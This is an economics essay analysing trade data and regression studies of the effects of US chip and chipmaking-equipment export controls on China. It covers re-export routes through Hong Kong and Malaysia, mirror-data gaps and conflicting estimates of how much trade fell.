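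Leaving Hong Kong out would now be a much bigger mistake. Hong Kong re-exported $124 billion of chips to the mainland from January to May 2026, equal to 52 percent of the mainland's $239 billion of chip imports, according to a Bloomberg review of official data reported in The Next Web's *Hong Kong now handles more than half of China's chip imports* (2026). Ten years ago the share was about a third. Bloomberg also calculates that Hong Kong has overtaken the mainland as the largest market for Taiwan's chips, although Taiwan's headline figures do not yet show this. An analyst who used only Taiwan's direct exports to the mainland could therefore mistake a change of route for an effect of the controls.

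Mainland China supplies about 40 percent of the chips that Hong Kong handles. Some of them go on to other countries, but others return to the mainland. If the 40 percent share also applied to Hong Kong's re-exports to the mainland, about $50 billion, or a fifth, of China's chip imports in those five months would have been chips that had already left China once. The true figure could be quite different, because the share covers chips for every destination. But some of China's chip imports, and some of the export boom described earlier, must come from the same chips crossing the border more than once.

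The Next Web gives ordinary reasons for shipping through Hong Kong, which charges no import tariffs, has frequent cargo flights and makes payment and currency conversion easier than on the mainland. Hong Kong has also bought more American-made chips since Washington tightened the controls, many of them from third countries. According to Bloomberg, these are probably chips that the controls do not cover, but the data do not identify models. Controlled chips need the same American licence whether they go through Hong Kong or directly to the mainland.

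### Chipmaking machines from Singapore and Malaysia

China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. That year its imports of this equipment from Singapore rose by more than 17 percent to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. These figures come from a Nikkei Asia analysis republished as *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* (2026). Imports from the three countries together rose by roughly 15 percent, so the American figure alone is a misleading measure of how much equipment China got from American companies.

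The figures point to machines built in Singapore and Malaysia rather than transshipment of American-built machines through a third country. China sorts its imports by origin, so a machine built in California should count as American even if it passed through Singapore. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei that the increase came mainly from American toolmakers expanding production in the region. Lam Research is building a lot of capacity in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA have manufactured in Singapore.

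Much of this trade is lawful, because most machines for mature-node factories need no licence wherever the maker builds them. The figures therefore don't show that toolmakers evaded the controls.

Even together, China's recorded imports from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia do not account for all American equipment sales to China. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion there in fiscal 2025, while China recorded about $11 billion of equipment imports from the three countries, some of it from other companies. Servicing and the companies' different financial years explain part of the gap, which is at least $8 billion. Machines from plants in other countries probably explain much of the rest. Nobody can tell how much each factor contributes without a breakdown of sales by plant.

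### Servers from Taiwan to Malaysia

Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This was 366 percent more than a year earlier and about 550 times the $3.4 million of March 2023. The exports first jumped in December 2023, shortly after Washington extended its controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. Many people suspected that the computers were reaching China through Malaysia.

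Some reports described similar figures as imports of GPUs, but the figures probably cover all computers and computer parts, including laptops. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives $1.96 billion for March, close to the total of about $1.93 billion for Taiwan's exports of computers and computer parts to Malaysia that month. Most of the increase must still have been AI servers, because ordinary demand for laptops could hardly grow so fast.

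The figures show that goods left Taiwan with Malaysia declared as their destination, but not whether the goods stayed there. Malaysia had a good reason to buy AI servers for itself. Investment related to data centres in the country between 2021 and mid-2025 exceeded 184.7 billion ringgit (about $43.6 billion), according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that officials approved another 95.8 billion ringgit (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026, 44 percent of all investment approved in the country.

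A rough calculation suggests that Malaysia could have housed all the servers, so the import figures are not too large for its own use. If a server with eight H100-class chips costs $300,000 and uses 10 kilowatts, Taiwan's exports of about $11.3 billion from January 2024 to April 2025 would be about 38,000 servers, needing 380 megawatts plus power for cooling. Malaysia's data centres had a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts in November 2026, according to Teoh. They had less in early 2025, and much of it ran ordinary computers, so there would have been less capacity to spare at the time.

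The timing is also inconclusive. The October 2023 rule gave Chinese companies a reason to obtain restricted chips illegally, but also a reason to rent computing power in Malaysia, which was generally legal. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. In early 2025 buyers also had a reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited Malaysia's purchases from 15 May.

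Tracing one server gives stronger evidence of re-export than trade totals do. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia. But a single case cannot show how much of the trade took the same route.

The controls would have failed to keep controlled goods out of China if servers went on there from Malaysia, but not if Chinese companies rented them in Malaysia. Epoch AI, a research organisation, leaves rented computing out of its estimate of smuggled chips.

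### How economists learned to read the gaps

Comparing an exporter's records with an importer's is called the mirror method, and the two sets of records are mirror data. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used it to study smuggling and under-declaration in trade from Hong Kong to China. They defined the gap for each product as

gap = ln(exports to China that Hong Kong recorded) − ln(imports from Hong Kong that China recorded)

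A positive gap means some goods left Hong Kong but are missing from China's records. One study used figures for 1998 and compared the gaps with China's total tax on each product, including tariff and value-added tax.

Fisman and Wei had to deal with re-exports first. In principle China counts goods that merely pass through Hong Kong as imports from the country that made them, so they compared China's figures only with Hong Kong's exports of its own goods. The totals were reasonably close, with China's about 14 percent lower. Hong Kong's re-exports of the same products to China were more than six times the imports China recorded from Hong Kong, so including them would have suggested a very large leak, most of which did not exist.

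China did not always separate the two kinds of trade correctly. Taiwan did not allow direct trade with the mainland at the time, so its companies often declared Hong Kong as the destination, and Chinese customs probably recorded some of these goods as coming from Hong Kong. For the average product, China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports, so anyone who looked only at the average gap would have concluded that there was no tax evasion.

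Fisman and Wei found the evasion by comparing products. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 3 percent more missing trade. Freight costs, delays and errors about re-exports can also create gaps, but there is no obvious reason for those gaps to be larger for products with higher taxes. The gap was also larger when similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that China's records listed some of the missing goods under the wrong code.

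Chinese furniture imports provide a good test. In 1996 the highest and lowest tax rates on similar kinds of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average. The gap between the two countries' records was 64 percent larger for the products with the highest rates than for those with the lowest, close to the 60 percent that the overall estimate implies. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, that difference fell to about 3 percent.

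The route goods take can also suggest evasion. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005) found in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* that China imported a larger share of a product through Hong Kong when its Chinese tariff was higher. Sending goods through Hong Kong brought no legal tax advantage, so evasion was a plausible reason. This reasoning is weaker for servers in Malaysia, because Chinese companies had a lawful reason to want them there.

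### Tariffs and America's missing imports

China now records more exports to the United States than the United States records as imports from China. This gap has grown greatly since the first trade war began in 2018. It widened by another $25 billion in 2025, according to *In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (2026), a post on Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The post attributes the gap partly to under-reporting of imports from China.

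Tariffs explain the direction of the gap well. American duties on dutiable goods from China averaged 34 percent in 2025, so importers had a strong reason to report less Chinese trade. The average for dutiable goods from Southeast Asia was 25 percent, and about half of the region's trade faced no duty. As one would expect, the gap with Vietnam is reversed, and America records more imports than Vietnam records exports. The widening of the gap after 2018 also fits this explanation, although there was already some discrepancy before then.

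American import figures overstate how much trade shifted from China to Southeast Asia, but the real shift was still large. In 2025, the American trade deficit in laptops and tablets fell by $24 billion with China and rose by $21 billion with Southeast Asia as manufacturers moved assembly. In chip trade with China, too, a mismatch between two countries' records could easily occur alongside a real change of route.

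### Servers from Malaysia to China

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz considers the difference of about $3.2 billion consistent with chip smuggling on that scale (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI).

This gap runs in the opposite direction from the one Fisman and Wei studied. In their case, Chinese importers of taxed goods had a reason to underreport, while exporters in Hong Kong did not. With AI servers, the exporter has the stronger reason to avoid attention, because American law restricts the shipment. China charges no tariff on servers, and its importers generally have no reason to comply with a foreign country's export controls. So if companies were sending restricted servers from Malaysia to China, more servers should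 appear in China's records than in Malaysia's. The direction of the gap is evidence of smuggling, though it could have other causes.

Freight and insurance charges and shipping delays, two of the usual explanations for gaps, are far too small to explain this one. Even if freight and insurance added 10 percent to China's figures, they would account for only $60 million of the difference on $0.6 billion of exports. Goods that left Malaysia in the last two weeks of 2025 might appear in China's figures for 2026, but that would make China's total for the period smaller. Goods that left in late 2023 and arrived in 2024 would make it larger, but they would need to be worth billions to explain the gap.

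A difference in product codes is a more serious possibility, as the Federal Reserve economists' comparison of Taiwanese and American records showed. If Malaysian exporters declared goods as computer parts and Chinese importers declared the same goods as servers, Malaysia's server exports would look much too low. Adding up codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 on both sides would remove most of this problem. If coding caused the gap, Malaysia would have recorded about $3 billion more in exports to China under the other two codes than China recorded in imports from Malaysia.

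The rules on origin complicate the smuggling explanation. A server made in Taiwan and sent on through Malaysia should appear in China's records as an import from Taiwan. It would be recorded as Malaysian only if a factory in Malaysia had assembled it or someone had entered the wrong origin. Both are possible, since Malaysia has server factories and Fisman and Wei found signs of similar errors in China's records of trade through Hong Kong.

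The same rules also suggest an innocent explanation. A Malaysian factory might sell servers to a distributor in Singapore or Hong Kong that resells them to a customer on the mainland. China would record imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record exports to Singapore or Hong Kong. To check this, an analyst could add Malaysia's server exports to those two places to its exports to China, then subtract the servers that stayed there or went elsewhere. If the result were close to $3.8 billion, little of the gap would remain unexplained. But many of those servers would still need an American licence, so explaining the gap this way would not show that the sales were lawful.

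Malaysia's treatment of re-exports could matter too. Countries generally exclude goods that only pass through in transit, but they differ over whether to count goods in free-trade zones, which customs treats as partly outside the country. In June 2026 Malaysian customs stopped a shipment of restricted servers worth 52.9 million ringgit ($12.9 million) in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, bound for another Asian country, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. If Malaysia's export figures left out such zones or excluded re-exports, a gap could appear even if every company obeyed the law. A fair comparison needs Malaysia's total exports, including re-exports.

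Comparing servers with other goods, or with earlier years, would test several of these explanations at once. Problems with free-trade zones or distributors in Singapore should also affect laptops, which the chip controls do not target. They should have affected servers before 2022 as well. An analyst could divide China's figure by Malaysia's for such cases to get a usual ratio, then apply that ratio to servers in 2024 and 2025:

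unexplained imports = $3.8 billion − (usual ratio × $0.6 billion)

| Usual ratio of China's figure to Malaysia's | Unexplained server imports |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3.2 billion |
| 2 | $2.6 billion |
| 3 | $2.0 billion |
| 6 | $0.2 billion |

Most of the gap would remain if China normally recorded twice as much as Malaysia, but almost none would if it normally recorded six times as much. Fisman and Wei used the same reasoning to compare goods with high and low taxes, rather than controlled and uncontrolled goods.

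Malaysia's rule change in July 2025 allows another comparison. According to The Diplomat, Malaysia did not treat Nvidia servers as controlled goods in June, and began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country in July. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) attributes the change to American pressure. If exporters without permits stopped declaring shipments, the monthly gap between Malaysian and Chinese records should have widened after July. If the permits discouraged shipments altogether, China's imports should have fallen. A gap that stayed the same would more likely come from differences in how the two countries keep records.

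Even if the gap is real, some of the servers may not contain restricted chips. Code 8471.50 also covers ordinary servers, and until April 2025 companies could sell H20 servers to China without a licence. The unit value could help tell ordinary servers from AI servers, despite its usual problems. An ordinary server might cost $10,000, while one with eight powerful accelerators costs several hundred thousand dollars. If China's $3.8 billion was for about 12,000 units, the average price would be over $300,000 and most of the money must have gone on AI servers. If it was for 380,000 units, few of them could have been AI servers.

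Smuggling through Malaysia could also exceed the $3.2 billion gap, because Chinese customs may have recorded some diverted servers as Taiwanese, and others may not have entered its records at all. Even if the whole gap came from smuggling, most of Malaysia's servers could have stayed in its data centres. The gap equals about 28 percent of Taiwan's exports of computers and parts to Malaysia between January 2024 and April 2025, and that export total leaves out the last eight months of the period the gap covers.

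Malaysian officials can check these explanations more directly than outside researchers can, because they have the original declarations, with company names and descriptions of the goods. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether companies had re-exported imported chips and, if so, whether they had done it legally, according to Teoh. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under scrutiny, had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. Matching individual Malaysian export declarations with Chinese import declarations would settle most of the remaining questions about codes, origin and destination, but China would also have to share its records.

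## Regression studies of the chip controls

A fall in exports to China is an effect of the controls only if exports would otherwise have been higher. Economists cannot observe the trade that would have happened without the controls, called the counterfactual, so they estimate it from trade that the controls did not affect. Their results depend a great deal on which trade they choose. One study found that American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by 63 percent after the October 2022 rule, and another found no significant change.

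### Building a counterfactual from monthly trade

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in trade affected by the controls with the change in similar, unaffected trade. If American processor exports to China fall by 60 percent while those to everywhere else fall by 10 percent, something other than the controls probably explains the 10 percent.

Trade economists usually make this comparison inside a gravity equation. The name comes from an old finding that trade between two countries grows with the size of their economies and shrinks with the distance between them. Modern versions replace size and distance with fixed effects, which are separate constants that the regression estimates for each group of observations. Hayakawa used monthly exports of 672 kinds of machinery and electrical goods from 36 countries to 190 destinations, from January 2018 to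 September 2023. In simplified form the equation is

ln(exports) = β × D + fixed effects + error

where D is 1 for American processors sold to China from October 2022 onwards and 0 for all other trade. The full equation has a separate D for each rule, exporter and product that Hayakawa studied. The percentage effect is exp(β) − 1, so a β of −1 means a fall of 63 percent.

Hayakawa's equation has four sets of fixed effects:

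| One constant for each | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter, importer and product | Lasting differences between trade flows | Korea has always sold China a lot of memory |
| Exporter, product and month | Changes in what a country supplies to everyone | A new factory opens in Taiwan |
| Importer, product and month | Changes in what a country buys from everyone | Chinese phone makers need fewer processors |
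| Exporter, importer and month | Changes in all trade between two countries | China puts tariffs on most American machinery |

Suppose that American processor exports to China fall from $100 million a month to $36 million. Each comparison changes the estimate:

| Comparison added | Change in the comparison trade | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −64% |
| American processors sold elsewhere | −10% | −60% |
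| Other countries' processors sold to China, relative to their sales elsewhere | −20% | −50% |
| Other American machinery sold to China, measured the same way | −20% | −37.5% |

Each row divides the share of trade that remains by the share that remains in the comparison. In the second row, for example, 0.36 / 0.9 is 0.4, a fall of 60 percent.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, American processor sales to China would have changed in the proportion that the comparisons predict. Economists can partly test this with an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each month before and after the rule. If the assumption holds, the effects before the rule should be close to zero. But an event study cannot separate the rule's effect from that of another change in the same month.

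### American chips

Hayakawa found that American processor exports to China fell by 64 percent in value and 56 percent in quantity after October 2022. The average price fell by an estimated 18 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of 38 percent to a rise of 10 percent. Hayakawa concludes from this that American companies sold fewer of the same processors rather than worse ones. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a substantial fall in quality.

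A loss of AI accelerators could not by itself have halved the number of processors. TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan, and accelerators are a tiny share of chips by count. Most of the missing processors must have been types that needed no new licence. The controls could still have caused the drop indirectly, for example if Chinese buyers avoided American suppliers that might be cut off later.

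The 56 percent figure also includes declines that began before the October 2022 rule, because it compares the average after that month with the average of the previous three years. In Hayakawa's event study, American processor quantities were much larger in 2019 and 2020 than after October 2022, and most of the fall in value after September 2022 came from lower prices.

Amplifier chips are a useful check because the October rule was not aimed at them. American exports of amplifiers to China fell by 33 percent in value, about the same as memory (35 percent) and "other" circuits (30 percent). Something was evidently reducing American sales of all kinds of chips to China, relative to the comparison trade. If the amplifier figure measures that general decline, the additional fall in processor exports was about 46 percent.

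Bonnet and colleagues found a smaller decline, with American exports of the chips concerned falling by 21.6 percent. The margin of error runs from almost no change to a fall of 39 percent. Their monthly data run from January 2017 to August 2024 and cover exports from the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Malaysia under 32 six-digit codes for chips, wafers and equipment. They studied four American rules that applied to China as a whole, from June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, and left out additions to the Entity List.

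The size of the fall depends on the estimator. The 21.6 percent estimate comes from Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood (PPML), which works with dollar values, keeps months with no trade and gives large trade flows more weight. Ordinary least squares on logarithms, the method Hayakawa used, drops months with no trade and gives a 10 percent fall the same weight in a small flow as in a large one. With this method, Bonnet and colleagues estimated a 36 percent fall, which suggests that smaller categories of chip lost more, in percentage terms, than larger ones.

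Their category is also broad. The October 2022 rule affected 11 of their 13 chip codes, but only five of the 13 are for integrated circuits and their parts. At least six of the affected codes must therefore cover other goods, such as diodes, transistors, switches, or solar cells and LEDs (which share a code). The list leaves out computers and computer parts, so it misses any accelerator that crossed a border on a board or in a server.

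Bonnet and colleagues also express their results as the export tax that would have had the same effect:

export-tax equivalent = −(proportional change in exports) / trade elasticity

The trade elasticity is the percentage by which exports fall when their cost rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 5, a common value for manufactured goods, a tax of 4.3 percent would cause the same fall in American chip exports, or 7.2 percent using the larger estimate of the fall. Across both estimates, elasticities from 3 to 7 give equivalent taxes of 3.1 to 12 percent.

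The tax equivalent of 4 or 5 percent averages most American chips, which faced no new restriction, with a few that could not be sold to China at any price. It is useful for comparing the controls with tariffs in terms of lost sales, but it is a poor measure of how hard it became for Chinese companies to buy the chips the controls targeted.

### Conflicting results on chipmaking equipment

The studies disagree most about the machines that make chips:

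| | Hayakawa | Bonnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Last month of data | September 2023 | August 2024 |
| Equipment affected | One code, 8486.20 | Five of 17 equipment codes |
| American exports to China | −63% | No significant change |
| Dutch or EU exports to China | Netherlands: −29%, not significant, or −61% with the 2023 rush separated | EU: +139% |
| Japanese exports to China | No significant change | +65% |

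Bonnet and colleagues found that the six other exporters' combined sales of the affected equipment to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. They equated this increase with the effect of an export subsidy of between 4.5 and 13.2 percent.

Much of the disagreement over American machines comes from the studies' choice of which trade to compare them with. Suppose that American and foreign toolmakers each sell China $100 million of equipment a month. Chinese demand then doubles, foreign sales rise to $200 million, and American sales stay at $100 million. Hayakawa's fixed effects for importer, product and month compare American sales with other countries' sales to China, so he would estimate a 50 percent fall. Bonnet and colleagues compare American sales to China with American sales elsewhere and with sales of other goods, so they would find no change.

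The right answer depends on why Chinese demand doubled. If Beijing's spending on new factories raised demand, American companies would have shared in the growth without the controls, so the controls halved their potential sales. If Chinese companies bought more only because they feared the controls, American sales would have stayed at about $100 million without them, and the estimate of no change is right.

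Factory locations also distort the estimates. Hayakawa's comparison countries include Singapore and Malaysia, where American toolmakers have plants. When an American company fills a Chinese order from Malaysia instead of California, American exports fall and the comparison countries' exports rise, so one machine affects the estimate twice. The same shift inflates the result for other exporters in the study by Bonnet and colleagues, who count Singapore as a third country. Singapore's equipment exports to China rose by 94 percent, but some of those machines came from American companies.

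The choice of estimator does not explain the disagreement over American machines. When Bonnet and colleagues used ordinary least squares, they still found no significant change, and their estimate was slightly positive.

### The rush of 2023

On 31 March 2023 Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment, which took effect on 23 July. Dutch controls followed on 1 September. Chinese companies hurried to buy equipment before these dates, and Hayakawa's result for the Netherlands depends on how the regression treats the months before the controls took effect.

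Without a separate term for the rush that began in April 2023, Hayakawa estimated that Dutch equipment exports fell by 29 percent after October 2022, but the fall was not statistically significant. With that term added, the estimated fall after October 2022 was 61 percent and significant, and the rush raised exports by 285 percent from that lower level. Together, these estimates put Dutch sales from April 2023 about 50 percent above their level from January 2021 to September 2022, relative to the comparison trade (0.39 × 3.85 ≈ 1.5).

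Hayakawa's figures show a large rise in Dutch sales, similar to the rise Bonnet and colleagues found for the EU. Hayakawa attributes it to the coming Dutch and Japanese restrictions, while Bonnet and colleagues treat it as an unintended effect of the American ones. Both explanations are reasonable, since Washington was pressing the Netherlands and Japan to impose their own restrictions.

The measured change also depends on the starting period. Hayakawa estimates that Dutch sales had already fallen by 36 percent after the United States listed SMIC in December 2020. By these estimates, sales during the 2023 rush were up by about half from the period after the listing, but about 5 percent below their level from 2018 to 2020.

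The event study by Bonnet and colleagues is consistent with a rush to ship equipment before the allied controls took effect. Equipment exports from the six other exporters barely changed in the first seven months after a rule, then jumped by 95 percent in the eighth. For the October 2022 rule, the eighth month was June 2023, just before the Japanese deadline. Bonnet and colleagues think the delay may reflect a lasting reorganisation of supply, but they cannot distinguish that from a rush with their data.

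They also report that exports followed parallel trends before the rules, but the evidence is weaker than they say. In their table, equipment exports were significantly higher eight months before a rule than in the month just before it. Exports were also higher in six of the other eight earlier months, though not significantly. Exports may have been low in the month just before the rule, which would make the later increases look larger.

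Buying early can also make a control look effective when it has stopped nothing. Suppose Chinese buyers normally buy 10 machines a month, but make 30 of the next year's purchases in the three months before a new rule. They buy 150 machines in the year before the rule and 90 in the year after, a fall of 40 percent, but the two-year total is still 240, the same as it would have been without the rule. If the early purchases come after an American rule but before an allied one, as in 2023, the American rule seems instead to have raised trade.

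### Chinese subsidies

The Chinese government was paying for new chip factories throughout this period. Bonnet and colleagues put the first phase of its national chip fund at about $20 billion and the second, which began in 2019, at $28 billion. Factories planned under these programmes would have needed machines in 2023 with or without US export controls.

Hayakawa's fixed effects can remove such a change in Chinese demand because they compare countries selling the same product to China in the same month. Bonnet and colleagues cannot use them because the rules in their study apply equally to all exporters of a product to China. A separate constant for China's imports of each product in each month would therefore absorb the effect they want to measure. Without it, their 66 percent figure includes the effect of anything else that led China to buy more of the affected machines.

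A further test added constants for each destination, month and four-digit heading, which remove demand that the codes under a heading share. The estimate fell from 66 to 37 percent and remained statistically significant. Much of the original figure may therefore have come from a general rise in Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment. Some of the remaining 37 percent could also come from higher demand, if new factories mainly needed the machines in the affected codes.

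The subsidies also weaken the assumption that the controls and Chinese policy are separate events. Beijing may have increased subsidies because of the controls. If so, removing the effect of subsidies would also remove part of the controls' effect.

### Japan's own controls

In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi studied the controls on chipmaking equipment that Japan introduced on 23 July 2023. Exporters needed an individual licence to send the listed machines to China and most other countries, but could still use broader licences for sales to 42 countries, including Taiwan and Singapore. Using monthly export data from January 2021 to December 2023, the study found that Japanese equipment exports to China rose significantly both after the announcement and after the controls took effect.

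Their explanation is that the controls cover too narrow a range of machines to show up in the statistics. Japan's export tables have a single line for everything under HS code 8486.20. China's import tariff has ten lines, but even those mix restricted machines with unrestricted ones.

The comparison countries may be another reason. After March 2023, Japanese equipment exports to the 42 countries fell, mainly because Taiwan bought less. That drop makes the rise in Chinese purchases look larger, even if the Japanese controls did not cause the drop. If toolmakers used the spare capacity to fill Chinese orders, as some told congressional investigators, the fall in Taiwanese demand also raised sales to China.

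Hayakawa and colleagues compared the affected equipment with 27 similar products, such as machines for making wafers. They had to assume that the controls would not change demand for those products. They argued that demand should not react within a few months because such machines last for years.

Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura studied the effects of American rules in two earlier papers, which Hayakawa summarises. One found that Japanese exports to China of advanced products used to make smartphones fell after the United States tightened its rules on Huawei, but that Japanese exports of inputs for making chips rose after it listed SMIC, the opposite of what the three researchers had expected. The other looked at American equipment exports to China, which did not change significantly after SMIC's listing but fell after October 2022, as Hayakawa later found.

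### A sudden rise in the number of machines

In Hayakawa's study, the value of American equipment exports to China did not change after SMIC's listing, but the average price fell by 44 percent and the quantity rose by 88 percent. Hayakawa suggests that China bought more of the cheaper machines for older chips, partly to prepare for further restrictions. That would be the opposite of what happened under the import quotas that led Americans to buy better cars. Hayakawa describes the controls as a maximum quality standard.

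The size of these changes is open to doubt. The listing applied to one company, and Washington presumed refusal only for licence applications covering items needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Quantity is also a poor measure of equipment, because customs may count a small tool and a lithography machine as one unit each. Hayakawa's event study shows price and quantity swinging sharply in opposite directions in some months before October 2022. The value figures are much more reliable, and they show no effect of the listing.

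### Korean memory and Taiwanese graphics boards

In *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, Kim and Cho (2024) used Korea's ten-digit customs codes and monthly data from January 2018 to March 2024. After October 2022, Korean chip exports to China and Hong Kong fell by 14 percent, and memory exports fell by 32 percent. The average price of memory fell by 35 percent, while the quantity hardly changed. They conclude that Korean companies switched to selling China cheaper, less advanced memory.

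Hayakawa's estimate for Korean memory is almost the same, a fall of 31 percent after October 2022 that also came through prices. But the October rule restricted machines for Chinese memory factories, not sales of memory chips in general, and controls on high-bandwidth memory came only in December 2024. Fewer AI servers in China would have reduced demand for advanced memory, but this indirect effect may be too small to explain the fall.

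The AI boom outside China could produce the same result. Korean companies send high-bandwidth memory to Taiwan, where factories package it with accelerators. Those shipments raise the average price of Korean memory exports to the rest of the world, the comparison trade. The relative price of memory sold to China would then fall even if Chinese buyers were getting the same chips as before.

The studies disagree about Korean memory exports in 2020, when the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chips for Huawei. Hayakawa found a fall of 39 percent after August 2020, and Kim and Cho found a rise of 33 percent. Kim and Cho had data only on Korean exports, so they could not compare Korea with other sellers of memory to China. If Chinese demand for memory rose strongly during the pandemic, Korean sales could have grown while Korea lost market share, and both results would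 be correct.

Results for Taiwan also differ. Hayakawa found no significant change in Taiwan's exports of "other" circuits to China, while Bonnet and colleagues found that its chip exports to China fell by 26 percent. They see the drop as a sign of how closely Taiwan's chip industry is tied to American companies and rules. Their data include the first months of 2024, when customers outside China were buying more AI chips. The controls may have kept China out of that growth, which would be an effect even if Taiwan's sales to China did not fall by much.

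Accelerators on boards fall under neither heading, so Hayakawa also examined Taiwan's exports under 8473.30, which covers graphics boards. From September 2022, when Nvidia's A100 and H100 began to need licences, these exports to China rose by about 26 percent in value and 40 percent in quantity. Hayakawa attributes the rise to Nvidia's reduced-performance chips, the A800 and H800, which were legal at the time.

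That explanation is plausible, but the value estimate is only weakly significant, and the code includes motherboards and many other parts. The data end in September 2023, a month before Washington restricted those two chips. If the explanation is right, Taiwan's trade under this code should have weakened in late 2023, though sales of the H20 may have offset some of the decline.

### What happened to the companies

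Studies of individual companies avoid some of the problems of customs codes. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, tracked American suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to US government restriction lists. They compared each supplier with exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

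Affected suppliers cut ties with both listed and unlisted Chinese customers. They ended relationships with unlisted customers 50 to 75 percent more often than similar companies did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared unlisted firms might pass goods on to listed ones or might be listed themselves.

The suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for this. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 percent in the weeks around a listing, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell. The listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and non-American companies that already supplied them earned more.

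The evidence on customer relationships comes from a database compiled from company filings, websites and news reports. Some relationships may have continued without publicity, since companies had good reason to stop advertising their ties to Chinese customers. The share prices and accounts do not have this weakness, but they cannot show which goods the companies stopped selling.

Japanese suppliers seem to have reacted in a similar way. Hayakawa and Ito, in *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations on Japanese Suppliers’ Exports*, identified Huawei's main suppliers in Japan and found that their exports to China fell in 2020 compared with those of other Japanese companies in the same industry.

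These losses are not evidence that the controls failed. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of the economists who worked on the American study, argues that lost sales matter less than the competitive position of American companies, and that a larger danger is foreign suppliers taking the sales and helping China catch up. The gains of non-American suppliers in the study by Crosignani and colleagues are therefore more relevant to the policy than the $130 billion.

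### When the controls affect the comparison trade

The controls also reduce trade in uncontrolled goods if they lead American suppliers to sell less to Chinese customers who face no restriction. If the controls cut controlled exports by 60 percent and uncontrolled ones by 20 percent, a regression that uses uncontrolled goods as its comparison will estimate a fall of 50 percent (1 − 0.4/0.8) and miss the drop in uncontrolled exports.

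Basker and Kamal (2026) provide direct evidence of this in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper. They used American export records that include each product's export-control classification, which the public statistics leave out. After the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected companies became less likely to sell the targeted goods there. These companies also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries. If the chip controls had similar effects, both of the usual baselines, sales of uncontrolled goods to China and sales of controlled goods elsewhere, would have been too low.

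The trade used for comparison can also rise because of the controls, for instance when buyers in neighbouring countries order machines that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, or order machines to pass on. Bonnet and colleagues found that exports of the affected equipment from countries other than the United States to Southeast Asia rose by 36 percent. Treating Southeast Asia separately from the comparison group increased their estimate of the rise in sales to China from 66 to 73 percent. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty over Chinese demand.

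They found no significant change in American exports of chips or equipment to Southeast Asia, and so no clear sign that American goods were reaching China by that route. But their export data do not include computers or computer parts, the categories where most AI servers would appear.

### Diluted treatment and the limits of precision

All these studies treat whole codes as controlled when the rules cover only some of the goods in them, which usually makes the estimated effect too small. Finer codes have not solved the problem. Kim and Cho tried to isolate the restricted products by matching Korea's ten-digit codes to American export-control numbers, but about 92 percent of Korea's chip exports to China and Hong Kong matched a control number, since most chips have one even when no licence is necessary. They could not find a match for 3A090, the number for the AI chips that the October 2022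 rule restricted. Using the control numbers increased the estimated fall in memory exports from 25 to 32 percent but slightly reduced the estimated fall for all chips.

The same methods find very large effects when restrictions cover most of the goods in a customs code. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Hayakawa found that American processor exports to Russia fell by 78 percent in value. Bonnet and colleagues found that other countries' exports of the affected chips to Russia fell by about 93 percent, although they warn that wider sanctions contributed. One would expect smaller effects for China if most of the chips in these codes remained legal to sell there.

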